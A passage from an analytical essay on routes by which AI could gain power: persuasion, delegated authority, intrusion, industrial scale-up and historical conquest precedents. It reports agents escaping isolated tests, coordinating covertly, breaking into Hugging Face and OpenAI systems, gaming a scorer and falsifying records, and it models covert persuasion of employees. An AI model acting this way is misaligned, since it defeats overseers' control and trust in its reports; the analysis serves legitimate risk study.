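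The covert version probably had less effect partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which gave it few chances to argue. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time to fade. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A system that tries to influence people secretly may have a much smaller effect than one that does so openly.

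Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found few signs of AI persuasion outside experiments. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would lead to 1,700 to 3,400 such long exchanges. If each worked as well as the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, they would change the views of roughly 360 to 710 people, which could decide a very close race but not an ordinary one.

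Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of spending on AI-generated advertisements, and that polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect elections and polls, and the advertisements were not conversations. His other example is foreign influence operations, most of which attracted almost no real readers. A Russian operation that OpenAI described in October 2026 was more successful, and some of its claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But to supply some of what ChatGPT could not, the operators had also set up a front research center in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

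The cost of reaching people also limits the value of being a better persuader. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Conversations have become very cheap, but the total cost has fallen by only a quarter to a half, much as Amdahl's law would predict.

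### From a changed opinion to obedience

A party with power over someone can get that person to act when it matters, repeatedly, and despite other people's objections. Changing someone's survey answer is only a first step toward that power. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on both political behavior and attitudes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that the two effects can be uncorrelated, so a system that excels at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act.

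The effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating after about four and a half months. A persuader who needs continued cooperation therefore has to persuade people again or have some other influence over them, whereas an employer can expect staff to return because it will pay them again.

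Frequent conversations might provide that hold. An AI companion that talks to someone every day has many chances to renew its influence, and none of these experiments tested such a relationship. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after complaints from users who were attached to the model and didn't need a new argument each time to act. This is one of the few known cases in which loyalty to a model helped change what its owner did with it.

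Other people can also undo persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI models could substantially raise as well as lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The company that supplies a persuasive model can decide which positions the model will argue for, so it may have more power than the people who use the model.

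Evidence on whether warnings protect people from AI persuasion is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling people an AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning gave some protection, in two studies with 3,208 people in total. The topics and warnings differed, so both results may be right. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research requires people to take part in the conversation and leaves aside whether they consider such outreach legitimate. Voters who resent a campaign for using AI may punish it even if its arguments convince them.

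Gaining an asset can require persuading far fewer people than winning an election does. A system that needs access to a data center might have to persuade only one employee. If each employee it contacts has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one of 200 agrees is about 87 percent. But if 5 percent of those who refuse report the attempt, and one report is enough to alert the company, the system has only about a 17 percent chance of persuading someone before the company is alerted. The outcome depends heavily on the reporting rate, which a company can raise by training its staff. The experiments provide little evidence about whether 1 percent is realistic, because nobody in them risked a job or a prison sentence by agreeing.

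### Authority that people hand over willingly

A system can also gain authority without arguing for it. Sotala gives the example of an AI adviser whose advice had always been good, so nobody wanted to risk ignoring it. Suppose an adviser answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a manager answers 80 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree on 23 percent of questions, and the adviser is right in about 83 percent of those cases. A manager who wants good results should therefore usually defer to the adviser, and the company may eventually stop paying for a second opinion.

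A system's record of correct answers is less reassuring if the questions change. A run of 1,000 correct answers gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent, but only for similar questions. The question of whether the system should control the company's bank accounts differs because the system may have an interest in the answer. A system with harmful goals could give honest advice for years and mislead people only when the stakes were high enough.

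In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about how far such delegation should go. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

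Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes. A passenger can get out of the car, and a city can ban the fleet. But many small delegations could add up to something closer to government. If one company's models approved loans, screened job applicants and drafted regulations, each use might look like a task, and no legislature would have voted on their combined use. The dispute shows that some people who build AI would welcome a large transfer of authority, but not that one has happened.

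Delegated authority is formally the easiest to take back, because a board or a government can withdraw it. But this may be hard in practice if the people who used to do the work have left or lost their skills. The "digital workers" that Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur warn about in *Up the Stack* would create the same problem in a single company.

### What AI agents reached in the 2026 intrusions

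In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on computers it believed were isolated. The models broke out, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates.

| 2026 | What the agents did | How the owner responded |
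|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed in late May, but the significance was not widely understood |
| July 4 to 8 | Caused an outage in a shared software service, then regained internet access after its repair | OpenAI rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 10 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face removed them and disclosed the intrusion on July 16 |
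| July 13 to 19 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI detected unusual activity on July 19 and began stopping the tests |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Much of their strength came from working in large numbers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated by assigning work to many others, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone.

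Their control did not last. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines, canceled stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. The company found no tampering with the public models and data on its platform. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes the access the agents gained from how they used it. They had obtained permission to change some of the company's software, but Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in anything it released. The agents had enough access for a much more serious attack but apparently did not carry one out.

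Some losses were harder to reverse. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. An owner can quickly lock an intruder out of a server, but it cannot make other people delete data they have already downloaded.

The agents do not seem to have wanted lasting control. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can gain access to a real company's systems within days, but because these agents did not seem to be trying to keep that access, it is weak evidence about how long they could.

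The agents took some steps to hide what they were doing, at least from the scorer. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. An owner who relies on a system's own records to detect misconduct could miss an intrusion by a system that does more to hide it than these agents did.

Both companies used the episode to strengthen their defenses. Hugging Face had detected the attack with the help of AI, which it then used to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The leading commercial models were little help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its controls on internet access. One of its security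 engineers said it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Fortune reported in August 2026. The agents had revealed what they could do, which prompted people to restrict later systems.

Fortune also noted that the law is unclear on whether OpenAI's agents count as separate entities or as an extension of the company. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If courts hold companies responsible for their agents' break-ins, the companies will have more reason to prevent them.

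Other companies had similar problems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major AI companies.

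### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Intruders depend on software flaws, which AI has made much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

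The number of flaws that attackers use can grow even if their share of all flaws stays constant. At 1.4 percent, attackers would use about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, roughly twice as many as the year before. But attackers still could not use most of the flaws AI discovered. Many flaws are in software that few people run, or give an intruder little of value. An attacker also needs a target worth the effort and a way to profit from it, so the ability to find flaws also needs complementary assets to be useful.

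Defenders face a bottleneck too, because somebody has to check each reported flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the reports were probably recent, and some maintainers may have made repairs that the list did not yet show.

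Large companies can fix flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security. It credits language models for the volume. A company that controls its own software and can update its customers' machines has an advantage over a volunteer who maintains a widely used program in the evenings. A skilled intruder is therefore more likely to get into systems whose owners lack the staff to fix them, and those systems may not contain the assets the intruder needs most.

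### How long each kind of access lasts

The routes differ most in how easily owners can reverse them.

| Route | Speed | What the owner can see | How the owner can take the asset back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | As fast as the seller can deliver | A customer, though perhaps not who is behind the order | End the contract or let it expire; a completed sale is usually final |
| Persuasion | Minutes per conversation, after getting attention | An open attempt, but perhaps not a covert one | Change their mind, if the asset is still theirs |
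| Delegation | Usually slow, because trust takes time | The whole arrangement | Withdraw authority, if someone else can do the work |
| Intrusion | Days, in the July attack | Little until something raises an alarm | Block access and rebuild systems; copied data stays copied |

Gaining assets quickly matters less if access to them is brief. When assets are gained and lost at a steady rate, the average number held equals the number gained per day times the average number of days each is kept. An intruder who takes over 20 servers a day and loses each after five days will hold about 100. Holding 10,000 would require breaking in a hundred times as fast or keeping each server for 500 days. A customer with no hacking skill who rents 20 more servers each day on one-year contracts will eventually hold 7,300.

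An intruder could try to make its gains last by stealing money and using it to rent computers. The rental company would then have a contract and a reason to keep the machines running. But the intruder would need an account in somebody's name, and investigators could trace the payments. If they did so in time, they could freeze the account and end the rental.

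## Experiments, factories and regulatory approval

A skilled intruder can copy a company's data, but it cannot steal trial results, power lines or licenses that do not exist yet. Someone has to produce these assets first, and that takes time even for a party with plenty of money and willing staff. Superior thinking can save some of that time, depending on what causes the delay.

### One AI-designed drug

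Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) describes it as the first new drug that generative AI designed for a new target that AI had also discovered. A target is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. The table gives approximate dates, based on the company's announcements.

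| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Safety tests in laboratories and animals | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| First tests in healthy volunteers | November 2021 to mid-2023 | 19 |
| Phase II trial in 71 patients | Mid-2023 to November 2024 | 17 |
| Preparation for a larger trial | November 2024 to September 2026 | 22 |
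| Phase III trial and regulatory review | From September 2026 | Unfinished |

AI shortened the first stage most. Insilico says conventional methods take two and a half to four years to produce a drug ready for safety tests, so AI saved roughly 12 to 30 months. The later stages took about as long as they do for other drugs. In the Phase II trial, each patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but recruiting patients and analyzing the results stretched the trial to 17 months. Planning, fundraising and talks with regulators probably account for much of the 22-month delay before the next trial, since that delay did not depend on how fast anyone's disease progressed.

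The Phase II results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20.3 milliliters. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlap, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial on September 9. No regulator has yet approved the drug.

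Nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease as rentosertib, took about three and a half years to go from its first Phase III patient to American approval in 2014. If rentosertib succeeds at the same pace, it will be approved in early 2030, about ten and a half years after the work began. Design would account for 18 of those 126 months, so by Amdahl's law even instant design would have shortened the total by only a seventh.

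Better design could save more time by preventing failures. If 90 percent of the compounds that enter trials fail, a company needs ten attempts on average for each success, and doubling the success rate would halve that number. A 2024 review in *Drug Discovery Today* by Jayatunga and colleagues found that AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent of the time, better than the historical average. They passed Phase II, where a drug first has to show signs of working, about 40 percent of the time, roughly the usual rate. Only ten had completed Phase II, so the review could easily have missed a real improvement.

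Trials could also be shorter if they relied on an early sign that a drug works. Insilico measured rentosertib's effects with six "clocks" that estimate a person's biological age from proteins. But regulators mostly judge a drug by how patients fare, so such a clock could shorten a trial only after other studies, which would also take years, had shown that it predicts survival or lung function.

### More ideas than scientists can test

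Scientists in many fields now have ideas faster than they can test them. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments.

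Discoveries can hold steady or increase while the backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a year and one idea in ten is right. If AI raises the number of ideas from 12 to 50, the laboratory still makes one discovery a year and the backlog grows faster. But if AI also selects which ideas to test, and one in five of those is right, the same ten experiments produce two discoveries. The survey did not measure the quality of the untested ideas, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering.

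Among scientists who save time by using AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work. Mathematical results can be quick to check, but in physical fields checking a prediction means running the experiment, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. This helps explain why AI's successes in mathematics have not been matched by new medicines.

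The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found in *Science at the Frontier* that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. If experiments are the bottleneck, much of the reported time saving comes from work that wasn't holding up discovery.

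An AI system also needs credibility to get an experiment run. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for tests of AI-generated hypotheses without good reason to expect a finding. A system with a long record of correct predictions could get its hypotheses tested sooner, but it would need experiments to build that record.

### Diagnosis and permission to practice

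In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them. The test simulated a consultation. The system could ask for more information about a patient and order tests, and then revise its opinion as the results came in. Human physicians worked through cases in the same way. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

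| Cases | MAI-DxO correct, % | Physicians correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83 | 36 with reference materials, 22 without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 | 47 |

The very large gap on the hard cases exaggerates the system's lead over a hospital. The physicians were generalists working alone, and 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that specialists or teams normally handle such cases. The study also did not test whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans to compare the system with physicians on real patients at a Boston hospital.

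Even a perfect test score would not let MAI-DxO practice medicine. It cannot prescribe drugs, and it has access to patients' records only if a hospital provides them. If a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, the family needs a person or company to sue. A recent graduate who would score far worse on the test can get a medical license, carry insurance and see patients.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) extends Teece's theory to cover this kind of obstacle. It defines "accountability assets" as complementary assets that make an AI system's output legitimate and open to review, and make an identifiable party responsible for it. Examples include records of evidence, review procedures and a professional's signature. A useful diagnosis has "task value", but it has "accountable-use value" only if a hospital can act on it and defend that decision afterwards. A general AI model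 might match a specialized product's task value and still lack accountable-use value.

Hydari and Muzaffar theorize that whether a company can safely buy a piece of work from an outside AI system depends on how much it costs to check the output and how easily responsibility can move to the supplier. Figures extracted from invoices are cheap to check, and a contract can make the supplier pay for mistakes. An auditor who signs a company's accounts, however, remains responsible no matter who did the calculations. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that work will stay with the accountable organization if checking is expensive or responsibility cannot move. They illustrate the theory with cases from several professions but do not test it on data.

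The owner of a diagnostic system could hire licensed doctors to sign its diagnoses. A doctor who spends ten minutes reviewing each one can approve 48 in an eight-hour day. A doctor who spends two minutes can approve 240, but the review may become a formality. The doctor would still hold the license and the liability, while the AI system made most of the decisions. Accountability assets can therefore slow the spread of a skilled system without ensuring that people keep control of what it does.

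Regulators sometimes authorize the machine itself. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting the image. Its developer had tested it on about 900 patients and took on liability for its performance. The authorization covered only one disease and one kind of camera. A system for general diagnosis would need evidence for far more conditions, or a regulator willing to approve it without evidence for each one.

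### Chip plants, electricity and robots

An AI company can rent existing computers in minutes, but adding to the world's supply takes much longer. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, though the comparison is rough because that plant makes older types of chip. Even once a plant is running, an advanced chip takes around three months to make.

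New electricity supply can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. Over that period, the queue of applicants grew, and grid operators had to study the effects of each project.

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 total. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable reported that the agency found this growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply, and developers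 will not build all of them.

A determined company can avoid some of the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a data center with 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. It ran gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, which led to a dispute over pollution permits. But xAI bought chips that Nvidia had already designed and TSMC could already make. Building this quickly depends on other companies' existing factories, and each company that buys the available turbines leaves fewer for others.

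Robots would let an AI system do physical work without hiring people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, which do useful work in factories, was doubling only about every eight years.

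Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes called reducers, which turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. The world makes about three million of one important type each year. A humanoid needs six of them, so current output is enough for at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no one else buys any.

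One estimate is that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million humanoids working around the clock, each as productive per hour as a person, would do the work of about 42 million people on 40-hour weeks, or a little over 1 percent of the world's workforce. They could staff many factories and laboratories, but would be far too few to replace human labor in general. The production estimate assumes that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, so it may be too low if much better planners are available.

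### Simulation, automated laboratories and human hands

Good enough simulations can replace physical tests. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and it has since maintained its weapons with computer models and smaller experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that if scientific reasoning becomes abundant, researchers may want to prioritize simulations that settle a large branch of later work, even if their immediate results have little value.

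But simulations depend on what people have already measured. The American weapons models rest on data from the old tests. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. No comparable records exist for how a new drug affects a whole human body over several years, so a superhuman modeler would probably have to request experiments first. It might need fewer than a human team, because it could choose the most informative ones and learn more from each.

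Automated laboratories could run some of those experiments day and night. Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 is an early example. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that such laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be very expensive. Better robots could remove many of these limits, but a cell culture that needs two weeks to grow would still take that long.

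An AI system can get physical work done before capable robots are available by directing people. It could guide a technician through an unfamiliar procedure or coordinate thousands of construction workers. AI-directed human labor is the first of three phases in one argument about how AI could transform physical production.

### The industrial explosion

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss what they call an industrial explosion. First, people directed by AI build more robots and factories. Robots then take over this work, so production no longer depends on the number of human workers. In the last phase, factories assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for physical output eventually doubling every week.

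In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more cautious calculation that assumes no new physical technology. He starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He then removes the need for human workers and adds the cost of the robots and chips that would replace them. Using a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculates the fastest that such an economy could grow if it used its output to build more capacity.

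A simplified formula shows the main idea:

doubling time in years = 0.69 / (*s* × *n*)

Here *n* is the value of new equipment that each dollar's worth of equipment could produce in a year, after replacing what wears out, and *s* is the share of this output that people reinvest. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which implies that *n* is about 0.83. Full reinvestment would halve this to about ten months. Binder's own headline figure is roughly a year, or well under two years with construction delays.

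People today consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them, but robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker and ran around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

The explosion would start slowly because few robots exist yet. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation first doubles in about four years, then doubles again in another two. During the first four years, a party with a superhuman planner would still be competing with everyone else for turbines, machine tools and construction crews.

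Binder answers several objections. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive minerals would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy using solar, batteries and nuclear power could still double about every two years. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year. This last reply is weaker for tasks that need a particular license or years of training, since a displaced driver cannot quickly become a drug inspector.

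The tables also describe whole industries. They show that American industry could in principle make everything an automated economy needs, but not whether one specialized supplier of gearboxes or chip-making machines could double its output in a year. Denain and Rivière's study looks for such shortages and finds one, in gearboxes, that suppliers could ease within a few years. Neither study has real evidence on how fast robots would build other robots, because no factory yet does this all the way from raw materials to finished machine.

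The argument also assumes superiority in much more than one capability. Binder's robots need AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, from engineering to controlling a crane. A system that was superhuman only at research would still need other systems or people for most of that work. Whoever owned the first factories, land and power plants would also have a large advantage. By contrast, if output doubles every year, an AI company with a three-week lead over an equally equipped rival would have only about 4 percent more output.

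Owning the means to build quickly could matter more than having the best AI. Suppose two countries start with equal industrial output. The first automates production a year earlier, but its output doubles only every two years because permits and construction are slow. Once the second automates, its output doubles every year, and it catches up after one year. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a similar possibility, in which an authoritarian state loses the race to build the best AI but wins the race to industrial dominance.

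### Limits that a government could remove

The Covid-19 vaccines show how quickly a drug can reach patients when governments make it a priority. Moderna settled its vaccine's design within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose on March 16, the Phase III trial began on July 27, and American regulators authorized emergency use on December 18. The 11 months from genome to authorization were shorter than the wait for Rentosertib's Phase III trial to start.

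Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. But Moderna still had to give about 15,000 people the vaccine and about as many a placebo, then wait for some of them to fall ill. If a trial needs 150 cases of a disease that affects 1 percent of participants a year, a company could follow 3,000 people for five years or 30,000 for six months. More money can shorten a trial like this, but it helps much less with pulmonary fibrosis, because recruiting more patients cannot show in one month what a drug does to the lungs over a year.

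| Step | Limits set by nature or existing equipment | Limits set by law or habit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a drug | Speed of the disease; side effects that appear late | Gaps between trials; slow recruitment; review times |
| Diagnosing patients | Time for laboratory cultures and scans | Licenses; liability; access to records |
| Making chips | Months of processing; scarce precision machines | Permits; working hours; caution about investing |
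| Powering data centers | Time to make turbines and transformers | Connection queues; pollution rules |
| Building robots | Gearbox supply; time to equip factories | Safety rules; reluctance to redesign workplaces |

Some barriers in the middle column are less absolute than they may seem. Gearboxes, for example, are in short supply because today's factories make too few of them, and no law of physics limits production to that number. Physics allows very fast growth, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double its mass in about two days. But nobody knows how to build a factory that grows like duckweed, and an AI system would have to find out partly by experiment.

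Law and habit may give way sooner if countries are competing. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for any country to keep choosing slow growth, and that output could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. A state that banned the robots would grow more slowly than neighbors that allowed them. But governments have resisted such pressure before. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, during an energy crisis, while other countries kept theirs.

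A government that waives a rule can decide who benefits. It could let one trusted company build without the usual permits, and revoke the exemption if the company became a threat. An AI system acting on its own would have no standing to apply for an exemption.

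## Military superiority, conquest and the difference between destroying and ruling

A government can refuse a permit only as long as it can enforce the refusal. A party that can defeat the government's army can take factories and power stations without permission. Some writers on AI have therefore looked to military history, where small forces have sometimes beaten much larger ones.

### Three conquests by small forces

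Daniel Kokotajlo, who was later lead author on *AI 2027*, made an influential version of this argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He describes three commanders who took vast territories or trade routes within a few years.

| Commander | Own soldiers | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first | Aztec Empire, several million people | Captured the capital in two years |
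| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Inca Empire, which was larger | Captured the emperor at once; Spain finished the conquest in 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | States around the Indian Ocean | Took a chain of strategic ports |

Kokotajlo stresses how small their technological lead was. Steel armor, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but men in armor still died in battle and gunpowder was scarce. Some of Albuquerque's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

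Kokotajlo guesses that the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations. He concludes that an AI system might take over with only somewhat better software, propaganda and strategic advice, without inventing new physical technology.

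If he is right about the cause, the conquerors had modest leads in several skills at once, not superiority in a single capability. They also had ships, immunity to some deadly diseases, and a claim to represent a powerful king. Their success is better evidence that a modest lead in a useful combination of skills can be enough.

### Disease, failures and support from home

Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, has changed his mind about how much disease mattered. After readers objected, he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he dropped that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests.

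The order of events in Mexico suggests that disease did matter. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in mid-1520. Smallpox reached the city that autumn and killed the new emperor, and Cortés returned to besiege it the following May. But Cortés also gained allies and built boats between his defeat and his return, so the timing alone cannot show which change was decisive.

Some historians estimate that the native population fell by about 90 percent over roughly a century and several epidemics. Even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90 percent before the siege, an empire 10,000 times as large as Cortés's first force would still have been 1,000 times as large. This arithmetic probably understates the damage, because an epidemic that kills commanders and farmers can weaken an army by more than the share of people who die. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the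 emperor whose sons were fighting a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Disease did not help Albuquerque, but he wanted ports rather than empires. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, so merchants could still send spices through the Red Sea.

Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick a few lucky winners, because the conquistadors had few failures. Historians know of several:

- Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four members of his expedition are known to have survived.
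- Hernando de Soto took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539, and died without conquering anything.
- Spanish forces needed three campaigns over two decades to control much of Yucatán, and a Maya kingdom further south held out until 1697.
- The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and later drove the settlers out of seven towns.

These expeditions had much the same weapons as Cortés, and Narváez had fought against him in Mexico. One likely difference is that none of these regions had a single ruler whose officials and tribute a conqueror could take over. Pizarro could give orders through the captured Inca emperor. Cortés tried something similar, although the historian Matthew Restall argues that the Aztec emperor stayed in control for months after his supposed surrender. The Aztecs' and Incas' institutions were therefore among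 the most useful assets the invaders could acquire.

Kokotajlo writes that the conquerors won more or less without support from home. They did have little or no help from their governments' armies, but Cortés relied on Spain's Caribbean colonies. At least half of the approximately 1,000 Spanish soldiers he had at the final siege had joined him after the invasion began. Many had come with Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, and others had arrived on supply ships.

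### Whether allies count against the claim

Cortés also had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the siege, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of his army. In Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader offered the conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage. Another objected that far more than a few hundred men had fought on the Spanish side. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI system would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward.

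A simple model of battle shows how much allies matter. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that if every soldier can fire at every enemy, then:

fighting strength = *q* × *N*²

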